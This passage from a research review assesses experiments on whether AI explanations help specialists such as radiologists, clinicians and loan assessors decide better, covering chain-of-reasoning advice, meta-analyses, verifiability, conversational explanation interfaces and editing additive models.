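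In a computer simulation, the researchers trained programs to detect fraud from exactly what an analyst would see on the screen. The results agreed with those of the analysts. This fits Guo and colleagues' proof that an explanation adds no information beyond what is already in the data and the prediction.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary medical prose. The largest trial of such explanations with specialists is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients, using a short description and one or two scans per patient. The cases came from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists wrote their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

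Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no help, and the other three each got advice from GPT-4 in a different format. The first format was a diagnosis with at most a brief rationale, which usually only restated the case. The second was a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification. The third was step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis. The researchers left all of GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

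| | Brief diagnosis | List of five | Chain of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the group without help | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| How often they followed right advice | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| How often they followed wrong advice | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

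(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the list, following the advice means giving the first diagnosis on it.)

Only the chain of reasoning made the radiologists significantly more accurate than they were without help (P = 0.001). Their accuracy with it was also 7.2 percentage points higher than with the brief diagnosis (P = 0.040) and 9.7 points higher than with the list (P = 0.004). The advantage over the list held for general radiologists and for specialists working on cases in their own field. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, which is another reason not to trust ratings.

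Only the comparison with the brief diagnosis measures the effect of the explanation. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations, and it got one more of the 20 cases right. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so that one case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. After they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with the chain of reasoning than with the brief diagnosis (P = 0.016). In a separate analysis of only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the radiologists were right 94.0 per cent of the time with the chain of reasoning, 89.6 per cent with the brief diagnosis and 95.8 per cent with the list, compared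 with 77.6 per cent without help. The chain of reasoning's advantage over the brief diagnosis was no longer significant, though discarding cases also makes a real difference harder to detect.

Despite the overall gain, the radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the chain of reasoning as with the brief diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that a chain of reasoning helps doctors notice errors, which is plausible in comparison with the list, whose mistakes the radiologists usually repeated. The chain was wrong in only four cases, and the groups received wrong advice about partly different patients, so the trial cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

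The list did badly even though it resembles the way doctors are taught to think. GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options make a list look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. That would explain why doctors missed diagnoses that were not on the list, but not why they so often chose the first option when the second was right.

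GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so this trial found no complementary performance either. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4 and presumably make fewer of these mistakes. That would make copying their answers safer on average, but it would not make the remaining mistakes easier to spot.

### Readable reasons that may not be the model's own

Written reasoning largely solves the vocabulary problem. A saliency map can only colour the lower right lung, whereas a doctor can read in a written explanation that the lung looks cloudy there and check this against the X-ray. But the model also generates the explanation, which may not describe how it reached its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge research showing that such explanations can be unfaithful.

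Suppose a pneumonia model relies, like the network in Rudin's example, on signs that an X-ray came from a portable machine, which staff bring to patients who are too ill to move. Its explanation for a diagnosis might still be that the patient's lower right lung is cloudy. The doctor finds the cloudy patch and accepts the diagnosis. The explanation is right about the lung, the diagnosis is correct and the patient gets the right treatment, but the doctor does not learn that the model relies on signs of the portable machine. She will be just as ready to believe the model about the next patient, whose lungs are clear and whose X-ray is harder to read.

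An explanation's fidelity to what caused the model's output may not matter much for one decision about one patient. A true observation about a scan is useful to a radiologist whatever caused the model to write it. Fidelity matters more to someone who wants to predict where the model will fail or to correct it, the two abilities that Weld and Bansal's definition requires.

Radiologists sometimes accepted GPT-4's diagnosis even when its reasoning contained errors they could have checked. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained an error, they followed it 94 per cent of the time. They may have recognised the diagnosis themselves and skimmed the rest. When the diagnosis was wrong, the reasoning was always wrong too, so a careful reader could have found an error, but the radiologists still accepted the diagnosis in about three cases out of ten.

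### Deliberately faulty explanations

If doctors only skim explanations, replacing good ones with nonsense should make no difference. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight clinicians at different career stages. The clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital records, first alone, then with a model's recommended dose, and then with both the dose and a list of the factors behind it, such as earlier blood sugar readings. At least a week passed between steps. The researchers measured how far each dose was from the one three specialists had agreed on.

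The clinicians' average error fell from 1.14 units of insulin without help to 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the explanation. Neither drop was significant on its own, but the total drop was. Most of the improvement came from the four junior clinicians. Confidence rose significantly in both groups, from 7.2 out of 10 without help to 8.5 with the explanation, so the senior clinicians became more confident but not much more accurate.

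For ten cases, He and colleagues then kept the recommended dose but, without telling the clinicians, shuffled the explanation so that each factor appeared with another factor's contribution. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make medical sense. The explanations became less helpful and sometimes harmful, most of all for the junior clinicians.

This is useful evidence that clinicians read explanations and are affected by their content. It does not show how much the faulty explanations worsened the doses, because He and colleagues' measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence. A clinician who became less confident after reading a faulty explanation would have lowered the score, even though losing confidence was a sensible reaction.

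The good explanations raise a different concern. He and colleagues thought the original explanations contained too many items that contradicted medical knowledge. In one, a patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down and his blood sugar had gone up, yet the explanation treated this as a reason for a lower dose. They added penalties that pushed the explanations towards what doctors would expect, and the same combination then counted as a reason for a higher dose. Experts judged 52.5 per cent of the items fully correct before the changes and 74.3 per cent afterwards.

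The penalties changed only the explanation, so the model still recommended the same doses. If the original item was an artefact of the explanation method, removing it made the explanation more accurate. But if the model had learned to respond to rising blood sugar in the wrong direction, the new explanation hid a dangerous fault. Similar penalties applied to the pneumonia model would have produced a list showing that asthma raises the risk of death, and the doctors would have had no reason to object. Making an explanation agree with medical knowledge makes it easier to accept, but it removes the unexpected results that help doctors find a model's errors.

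### Familiar terms and the chance to check

The trials used different tasks and measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The trials can still be compared on whether the explanation used the specialists' own terms and whether the specialists could check it against the case in front of them.

| Trial | Explanation | In the specialists' terms? | What they could check | Effect of adding it to the prediction |
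|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, neurosurgeons | Saliency map | No | Only the location | +0.8 points, not significant |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists | Named characteristic and its location | Yes | Whether the characteristic was there | +2.8 points, significant |
| Jacobs and colleagues, antidepressants | Four facts from the history | Yes | The facts, but not why they favoured the drug | No significant difference |
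| Jacobs and colleagues, antidepressants | Prescribing rules | Yes | Whether the rule was sound and suited the patient | No significant difference |
| Chen and Talwalkar, fraud analysts | Feature attributions | Partly | The details of the purchase, but not their share in the score | No improvement |
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists | Chain of reasoning | Yes | Each finding, on the scan | +7.2 points, significant, but partly due to better advice |
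| He and colleagues, insulin doses | Factors and their contributions | Yes | The readings, and whether the direction made sense | Error down 0.12 units, not significant |

Both significant gains came from explanations that named something a doctor could look for in an image. This partly supports the idea that specialists need both a familiar vocabulary and a way to check what they are told. Familiar terms alone were clearly not enough, since experts in the field wrote the prescribing rules and the rules made no significant difference. The psychiatrists could also check those rules, but they hardly used the advice the rules supported.

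None of these trials settles the matter, because none gave specialists identical predictions while varying only the vocabulary or only the chance to check. The dermatologists may have improved because they saw the images again, and the radiologists because GPT-4 gave them an extra correct diagnosis. A stricter trial would use the same diagnoses throughout, and explain half of them with a finding that doctors could verify on the scan and the other half with an equally readable reason that they could not verify.

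Chen and Talwalkar report an experiment that comes closer to isolating the value of checking, though the task was simplified and the participants were not specialists. The task imitated how conference organisers match submitted papers with suitable reviewers. Participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods mostly found them helpful, but made significantly worse choices than those who saw only the model's scores. The researchers then tried highlighting similar passages in the two documents being matched. These highlights showed participants where to look without describing the model, and participants who had them chose better than either of the other groups.

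## Meta-analyses, and why the experiments disagree

Explanations seemed to help dermatologists a little and neurosurgeons hardly at all. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it can show which result is more typical.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. To compare different tasks, the paper converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

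People did better with an AI than without one (g = 0.64), but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). On average, there was no complementary performance. The combination beat both when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In experiments by Cabrera and co-authors, for example, an AI was right 73 per cent of the time both when identifying birds and when detecting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81 per cent of the birds correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They judged 55 per cent of the reviews correctly alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which is less than they would have scored by copying it.

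Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The average gain over people alone was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Compared with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, the averages were −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Whether the participants were experts also made no significant difference.

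The same three researchers reached a different result about explanations two years later. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, describe a self-updating meta-analysis in which AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53), but the combination did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). This time, however, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

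### Differences between studies

This finding does not show that adding an explanation would improve a given system. Suppose a model's prediction raises junior doctors' accuracy by 10 points and senior doctors' by 2, and explanations add nothing. If researchers include explanations in eight of ten trials with junior doctors but only two of ten with senior doctors, the trials with explanations will show an average gain of 8.4 points and the others 3.6, solely because the two sets have different proportions of junior doctors.

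Such differences do appear in the data. In *AutoAnalysis*, online workers gained less from AI than other participants, and people gained more when the AI was better than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such characteristics overlap and call these comparisons exploratory. Their earlier finding has the same problem, since a real benefit from explanations could have gone unnoticed if researchers had mostly tried them on unpromising tasks. To isolate the effect of explanations, a meta-analysis would have to compare showing a prediction with an explanation to showing the same prediction without one, within each experiment, and then pool the differences.

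The newer result could still reflect a real improvement, because language models give explanations in ordinary prose, which specialists can read more easily than a chart of feature attributions. But an explanation that merely persuaded people to copy a better AI would also increase their gain over working alone. *AutoAnalysis* does not report that explanations brought people and AI closer to complementary performance, but only 171 of its 1,955 results include the AI's own score, so it could easily have missed such an effect.

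Pooling also cannot correct the flaws in weak studies. Ud Din and colleagues found their 51 studies of medical imaging too different to combine, so they counted results instead. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured an effect on clinicians' decisions, 23 reported a positive one. However, they rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias, and about 60 per cent as having a high risk.

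The rating depends partly on a study's size. Ud Din and colleagues put every study with fewer than ten clinicians in the high-risk group, however good its design, and admit that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. A small study is imprecise but not necessarily biased. A low-risk rating also did not mean that a study had tested specialists' decisions. One of the eight low-risk studies was only a survey, and another used 118 non-experts.

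The review describes what happened to clinicians' diagnoses in three of the eight. Explanations did not significantly improve the neurosurgeons' accuracy, more detailed explanations made clinicians less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer, and emergency doctors did not change their diagnoses. These results are much less encouraging than the count of 23 out of 34.

### Explanations that persuade

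The experiments may disagree because explanations make people more willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers to test whether explanations could do more than increase acceptance. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. In earlier experiments the AI had usually been much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people copy it looked helpful. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, 84 per cent for the reviews and 65 per cent for the logic questions.

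On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than people or the AI working alone. On the beer reviews they scored 89 per cent, against 82 per cent for people alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve these results, even when an expert had written them. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

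Whether such effects cancel depends on how often the AI is right. For a yes-or-no question,

change in accuracy = a × r − (1 − a) × w

where a is the AI's accuracy, r is the increase in how often people accept right advice, and w is the increase in how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right advice by 2 percentage points, because people accepted most of it already, and acceptance of wrong advice by 10.

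| AI's accuracy | Gain when the AI is right | Loss when the AI is wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +1.9 points | −0.5 points | +1.4 points |
| 84% | +1.7 points | −1.6 points | +0.1 points |
| 60% | +1.2 points | −4.0 points | −2.8 points |

So three researchers could report a benefit, no effect and harm from the same explanation, even if people responded to it the same way each time.

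Guo and colleagues found evidence of persuasion when they reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. People alone were right about half the time, and the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI made people 10 percentage points more accurate than showing them only its answer, and highlighting random words made them 7 points more accurate. Random highlights don't indicate whether a review is fake, so most of the 10 points probably came from people following the AI more often.

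Recent experiments also fit this account. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when a language model explained its predictions, but much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0 per cent of the time alone, 49.8 per cent with the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent with both the answer and an explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation did not make them more accurate.

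But persuasion cannot explain all the results. The neurosurgeons hardly changed their answers after seeing a saliency map, so the maps did little to persuade them. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with book reviews, explaining the AI's answer made people about 5 per cent more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people found it easy to judge the reviews that the AI got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

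### Answers that people can check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on that experiment, later proposed a more general account. Their paper *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people check the AI's answer with less effort than solving the problem themselves.

Their main example is a maze. The AI reports that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path can take a long time, but anyone can quickly follow a line and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the person knows not to rely on the answer, although there may still be another way through. A quotation can work the same way. If the AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can check the answer by reading it.

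Most explanations in these experiments do not allow such a check. An AI that wrongly calls a film review positive might highlight the review's praise for the special effects, and the reader would have to read on to discover that the reviewer thought the film was terrible. The problem is worse for predictions about the future. A model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend can list his age and criminal record, but the judge cannot use the list to verify the prediction. Mrs Hale's doctor can check an X-ray for a cloudy patch, but no explanation lets her verify a prediction that Mrs Hale will need intensive care within two days.

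If people can check advice, it can help even when it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine someone who identifies 80 per cent of pictures correctly, with help from an AI that is right about only 10 per cent. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she can accept those answers and work out the rest herself, which gives her an expected accuracy of

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 per cent

Fok and Weld classified 29 earlier results by whether people could use the explanation to check the AI's answer. In all five cases where they could, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, the combination also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

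Fok and Weld's account fits the results almost too well. They were classifying published studies, so knowing the results could have influenced their judgement of what people could check. A prediction made in advance would be a stronger test, and they offer one. Suppose people have to say which of a maze's three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the path to one exit will not help, because people still have to find the other two paths, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit will.

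Guo and colleagues reject the claim that an explanation has to be checkable. They think it can also help people make better use of what they already know, for example by suggesting that the model is unreliable in a particular case. Fok and Weld accept that this sometimes happens. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust it. But they think such obvious faults are rare, and that a doctor who finds one must then make the diagnosis without the model's help.

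Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of over-reliance, which is following advice that turns out to be wrong. Two loan applicants may have identical records and get the same prediction, yet one repays and the other defaults. A lender who trusts the prediction both times reasons the same way in each case, but only one of the decisions counts as over-reliance under the usual definition. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person, given what was known at the time. By that standard, participants in these experiments were sometimes reasonable to accept advice that turned out to be wrong.

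### Explanations with little to add

An explanation may also fail because people have already used the information in it. Guo and colleagues tested this with Bansal and colleagues' data on beer and book reviews. They calculated how much a perfectly rational person could gain by combining the explanations with the participants' decisions, instead of using the decisions alone. For nearly every type of explanation, the gain was close to zero. The participants could read the whole review and were already good at judging it, so a few highlighted phrases gave them little new information. Their actual accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

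People were so poor at recognising fake hotel reviews that they had much more room to improve on them. This could explain why highlights helped with one kind of review and not the other, even if the highlights were equally good for both.

Explanations could still have helped with the beer and book reviews, because the calculation covers only the information in the explanation itself. A highlight might also draw a reader's attention to a sentence she had skipped. The random highlights also made people more accurate, even though they gave them no useful information.

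### Learning when to rely on a model

People may also need practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. Without them, participants had little chance to discover which explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

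| Comparison with the better of human or AI | Results | Average g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. The difference in the table is large, but the result for explanations with feedback is so uncertain that it could be zero. The numbers of results in the table also add up to 172, although Vaccaro and colleagues counted only 142 with explanations.

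More importantly, this is another comparison between studies, since none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Such comparisons can mislead. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, for example, participants learned the correct answer after every case, and those who saw explanations did better than people or the AI alone. The experiment was part of the 2024 meta-analysis, so it presumably counts in favour of combining explanations with feedback. But participants who got feedback without explanations did just as well.

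Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also looked at three studies that had recorded every decision, and found that people learned to follow a better AI over time only if they had informative signals.

Doctors often lack such signals. Feedback works best when it is quick and accurate, but doctors may wait days for an outcome, and their own treatment can change it. If the pneumonia model rated an asthmatic patient as low-risk and her doctor sent her to intensive care anyway, the patient would probably survive. Her survival would seem to confirm the prediction, and the doctor might trust the model more.

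## User studies of interactive explanation and model editing

Weld and Bansal proposed letting people ask a model follow-up questions and correct it. Researchers have since built systems of both kinds and tested them with users. These systems can be judged by the two parts of Weld and Bansal's definition of intelligibility, which are whether users can predict the model's behavior and whether they can control it.

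### Typing a question

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system that answers typed questions about models that work from a table of features. It turns a question into an operation in four steps:

1. The user types, for example, "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?"
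2. A language model translates this into a short command, "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". It can produce only commands that the system can run.
3. The program selects those people and works out which features most influence their predictions. It tries SHAP and several versions of LIME, slightly alters the features that each ranks highest, and keeps the method whose top features change the predictions most.
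4. It inserts the result into a sentence that the developers wrote in advance.

A follow-up such as "What if they were twenty years older?" works because one command retrieves the group from the previous question. The language model translates questions into commands and does not write the answers, so it cannot invent a result, but it can misread a question. On test questions about a diabetes model, it produced the exact command 77 per cent of the time, but only 51 per cent when the question combined operations in a way that was new to it. The reply specifies the patients and the change it covers, so an attentive user can notice a misreading.

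Slack and colleagues asked 45 health workers, including doctors and nurses, and 13 machine-learning professionals to answer questions about the diabetes model. Each person answered five with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard, where they had to find the right chart themselves. If "could not determine" counts as wrong, the health workers got about 79 per cent right with TalkToModel and 49 per cent with the dashboard. The professionals got 94 and 46 per cent. TalkToModel also halved the typical time per question.

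These differences are large, but they show how well people can find information. For one question, participants had to give the probability of diabetes if patient 293's body mass index fell by five. They could type this what-if question into the program almost word for word and copy its answer. The study did not test whether the health workers could predict the model's response without the program.

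Of the health workers, 73 per cent said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future, compared with 54 per cent of the professionals. One professional would almost always rather look at the data and draw their own conclusion. By contrast, in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), health professionals with 20 minutes per consultation liked a chat interface to their patients' data because it saved time, and one would consider no longer reviewing the raw data by hand.

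### Predicting the model afterwards

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing prediction as Weld and Bansal meant it. Online participants guessed whether a model would classify various people as earning more than $50,000 a year. They then studied the model's answers for similar people, with explanations, and finally guessed again about the original people, without help. One group received all the explanations at once in a written report, while the other chose from the same explanations by clicking on questions in a chat window.

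The group that chose its own questions was better at predicting the model at the end (P = 0.004). The published statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of this group would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the report about 65 per cent of the time. The groups had started out about equal. They did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model, so a questionnaire asking only about that would have missed the effect.

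One reason for caution is that the groups did equally well on the predictions they made straight after each explanation, which is odd if one group was learning more. Another is that the analysis covers only 107 of the 200 participants. Mindlin and colleagues excluded people who justified a final answer by "work-life balance", a made-up feature that the explanations always listed as least important. Excluding people who had failed to learn this could distort the comparison, although the two groups ended up almost the same size.

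Among participants who chose their questions, the 15 who improved most asked significantly more often what would happen if a single feature changed. This fits Weld and Bansal's emphasis on what-if questions, though these participants also asked more questions overall. Yet they rated the what-if answers the least useful.

Letting people type any question may add little to this. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 working professionals an additive model that predicts bicycle rentals, along with its curves. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data so that it would make mistakes people could spot, such as predicting more rentals in strong winds. Some participants could ask a language model about the curves, while the rest had a fixed set of written questions and answers. All participants were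 then tested without either aid.

| | Language model | Fixed answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the model behaves | 50% right | 47% right | 20% |
| Questions about where the model goes wrong | 34% right | 31% right | 17% |
| Average error in estimating rentals | 101 | 98 | – |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. Both groups made better estimates than the model, whose average error was 121. The explanations may have contributed little to this, because participants saw the true number of rentals after each of 16 practice cases, and most people know that fewer people cycle in strong wind. Kruschel and colleagues call the results preliminary, and a study this small could miss a moderate benefit. Still, participants found only about a third of the faults, so they could not have corrected the rest.

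### Conversations that persuade

A conversation can also make people trust a model too much. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 online participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other groups could also explore explanations through a dashboard, a chat with ready-made questions, a similar chat that referred back to the user's own reasons, or a chat with a language model.

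| | Advice only | Dashboard | Ready-made questions | User's own reasons | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

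Explanations made people agree with the AI more often but did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. When people had judged an application correctly and then got wrong advice, they kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time without explanations, 29 per cent with the dashboard and 11 per cent after chatting with the language model. The language-model group did significantly worse than the dashboard group. Each participant saw only about three wrong recommendations, so each person's score is imprecise. The researchers also added the language-model group after planning the rest of the experiment.

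According to the paper's abstract, people understood the AI better with the chat, but the results do not support this. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the chats with ready-made questions. He and colleagues also compared the three features participants named as most important to their decisions with SHAP's ranking of features for the model. The match was significantly worse with the language model than with any other interface. This is an imperfect measure of understanding, since a person can understand a model and still disagree with it. He and colleagues suspect that fluent answers gave people an illusion of understanding.

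### Health professionals and chat

Specialists might be harder to persuade, but there is little evidence about them. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, compared a chat with a dashboard that gave the same kinds of explanation for a small decision tree predicting heart disease. They recruited ten people but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other cheating. The remaining five included a radiotherapist and a final-year medical student.

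When asked to name the feature that mattered most for one patient, four of the five participants answered correctly with the chat. With the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that mattered most across all patients, because the two rankings appeared next to each other. The chat led one participant to think that the predictions came from Gemini, the language model that ran the chat. Someone who believes this may judge the predictions by how well the chat is written. All five answered a what-if question correctly with both tools, but they could look up the answer.

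Barbu and colleagues describe two larger studies of clinicians, which mostly measured opinions. In one, 30 health professionals reported that a chat about diabetes risk helped them understand the model's assessments, but the study did not compare the chat with a dashboard. In the other, 63 surgeons and physicians rated plainer explanations higher than raw SHAP charts for trust and usability.

None of these chat systems lets users correct the model. TalkToModel has a "change" command, but it alters the patients' data, not the model. Such conversations can therefore meet only the first half of Weld and Bansal's definition.

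### Redrawing a curve

GAM Changer, the tool that *Interpretability, Then What?* introduced, addresses the second half. It displays an additive model's curves on a screen and lets people reshape them with a mouse. In one session, a machine-learning researcher operated the tool while discussing the pneumonia model with a physician and two other researchers. They edited the curve for age as follows:

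1. They saw that the predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level for patients 30 years younger.
2. They selected that part of the curve and clicked a button to level it, which gave patients over 100 the same age score as slightly younger ones.
3. The tool recalculated the predictions for a sample of 5,000 patients. Accuracy fell by 0.04 percentage points. Of the 28 patients whom the edit affected, the model now wrongly predicted that two survivors would die, which accounts for the whole drop.
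4. A list of features that set the affected patients apart from the rest showed that a disproportionate number were women, since women live longer.
5. The tool kept a history of the edits, so that the team could later review or undo them.

The edit may have been right even though it lowered accuracy. As with asthma, the pattern may reflect past treatment, and the physicians were unwilling to withhold care from these patients without strong evidence that their risk was really low.

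In another session, a physician edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The physician raised the risk for very low blood pressure because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. The lowest readings came from only 19 of 5,000 patients and were probably errors. The physician also smoothed out some implausible dips in the curve for breathing rate, but kept a flat stretch in the middle that a straight line would have erased, because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe that fast without having sepsis. A large hospital planned to adapt the edited model for use, but the case for the edits rests on the physician's reasoning, not on a trial with patients.

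GAM Changer gives people control in Weld and Bansal's sense, because users choose the shape of a selected curve. Whether the new shape is better depends on the user. Seven data scientists tried the tool on a loan model, and all gave it the highest mark for enjoyment, which measures only satisfaction. They disagreed about what to change. The model gave lower scores to applicants with hardly any debt, and five of the seven thought this made sense because such people have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, and another wanted to ask finance experts first.

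### The same error in two curves

Correcting an error in one curve may leave the same error in another. In the earlier pneumonia example, deleting an asthma term of −0.4 raised a hypothetical patient's predicted risk of death from 14.2 to 19.8 per cent. If training had instead split the −0.4 between asthma (−0.25) and a correlated feature, wheezing (−0.15), deleting the asthma term would have raised the predicted risk only to 17.5 per cent, because the wheezing term would still have lowered it.

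Removing the feature and retraining could be worse. Weld and Bansal point out that a learning algorithm extracts as much information as it can from the features it has, and so indirectly models those it lacks. Retraining without the asthma feature could shift most of its effect onto wheezing, where a doctor might not look for it. Yet one of the data scientists, who works in health care, reported removing features whose curves look wrong. GAM Changer avoids this problem because it leaves the other curves unchanged.

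Its list of features that set the affected patients apart also helps. For an edit to the asthma term, wheezing would probably be near the top, and a careful user could then check the wheezing curve. But the list only describes the patients, so the user still has to work out whether another curve contains the same error. One data scientist was happy to raise the scores of applicants with little debt because other features, such as the number of open accounts, would still reflect their inexperience. This overlap between features is reassuring if the lender wants to keep the pattern, but it also preserves dangerous patterns.

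### Corrections to a neural network

Weld and Bansal left open how to apply a user's correction to a model that nobody can understand. According to *Interpretability, Then What?*, researchers had made only limited progress on this by 2022. They could manipulate particular neurons to change a few concepts in generated images, control some aspects of a translation's style, or introduce basic concepts into generated text. These methods affected only a small part of a network's behaviour and were likely to have unknown side effects, so a doctor could not depend on them to correct how a network treats asthma in every patient.

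Changing only the explanation, as in the study of insulin doses, does not change the model's predictions. An additive model, if one is accurate enough, is better for a specialist who wants to change one response and see the full effect.

### Developers who write for other people

Whether people can question or edit a model also depends on its developers, who choose which questions people can ask, word the answers and label the curves. In *Beyond SHAP and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues (2025) tested how well developers explain a model to people without technical training. They asked 124 participants in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning to write explanations for an imaginary smartphone device that photographs the retina and checks for diabetic damage. Nurses or trained volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes.

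Each participant received one of six versions of a policy on explanations. The policy was either short or detailed, and it either stated no purpose or gave one of two: preserving people's dignity, or helping people and AI work together. Most participants could run standard explanation software, but the researchers judged most of the results meaningless to non-technical users. One participant tried to explain the model with pictures of a neural network's layers. Another presented unformatted accuracy figures and charts with no description.

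Neither the length of the policy nor its stated purpose made a meaningful difference. Explanations that followed the policy more closely were not generally more meaningful either. The experiment shows that detailed guidance worked no better than brief guidance, but it can't show whether guidance itself helps, because everyone received some version of the policy. The researchers judged the explanations themselves, although they had interviewed doctors and patients beforehand. Professional teams with designers might do better than students.

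Abba Omar and colleagues blame a failure to imagine users' needs, and recommend teaching developers to imagine them. They report that users tend not to want technical detail and care more about whether a model is involved, what data it uses and whether an outside organisation has checked it.

In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) give health-care developers more detailed guidance, including which explanations and measures of uncertainty to prepare. They state that this preparation cannot replace studies with users. They also want clinicians on the team from the start, which would reduce how much developers have to guess about their users.

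## Teaching experiments: can specialists learn what a model knows?

A clinician who copies a model's recommended dose, or reads an answer in a chat window, needs the system again for the next patient. In a teaching experiment, people study something a model has learned and then work on new cases without the system. Researchers check whether they do better than before, or better than people who studied only examples. Berliner and Day would have passed such a test if they had put Thompson's table aside and won the ending themselves.

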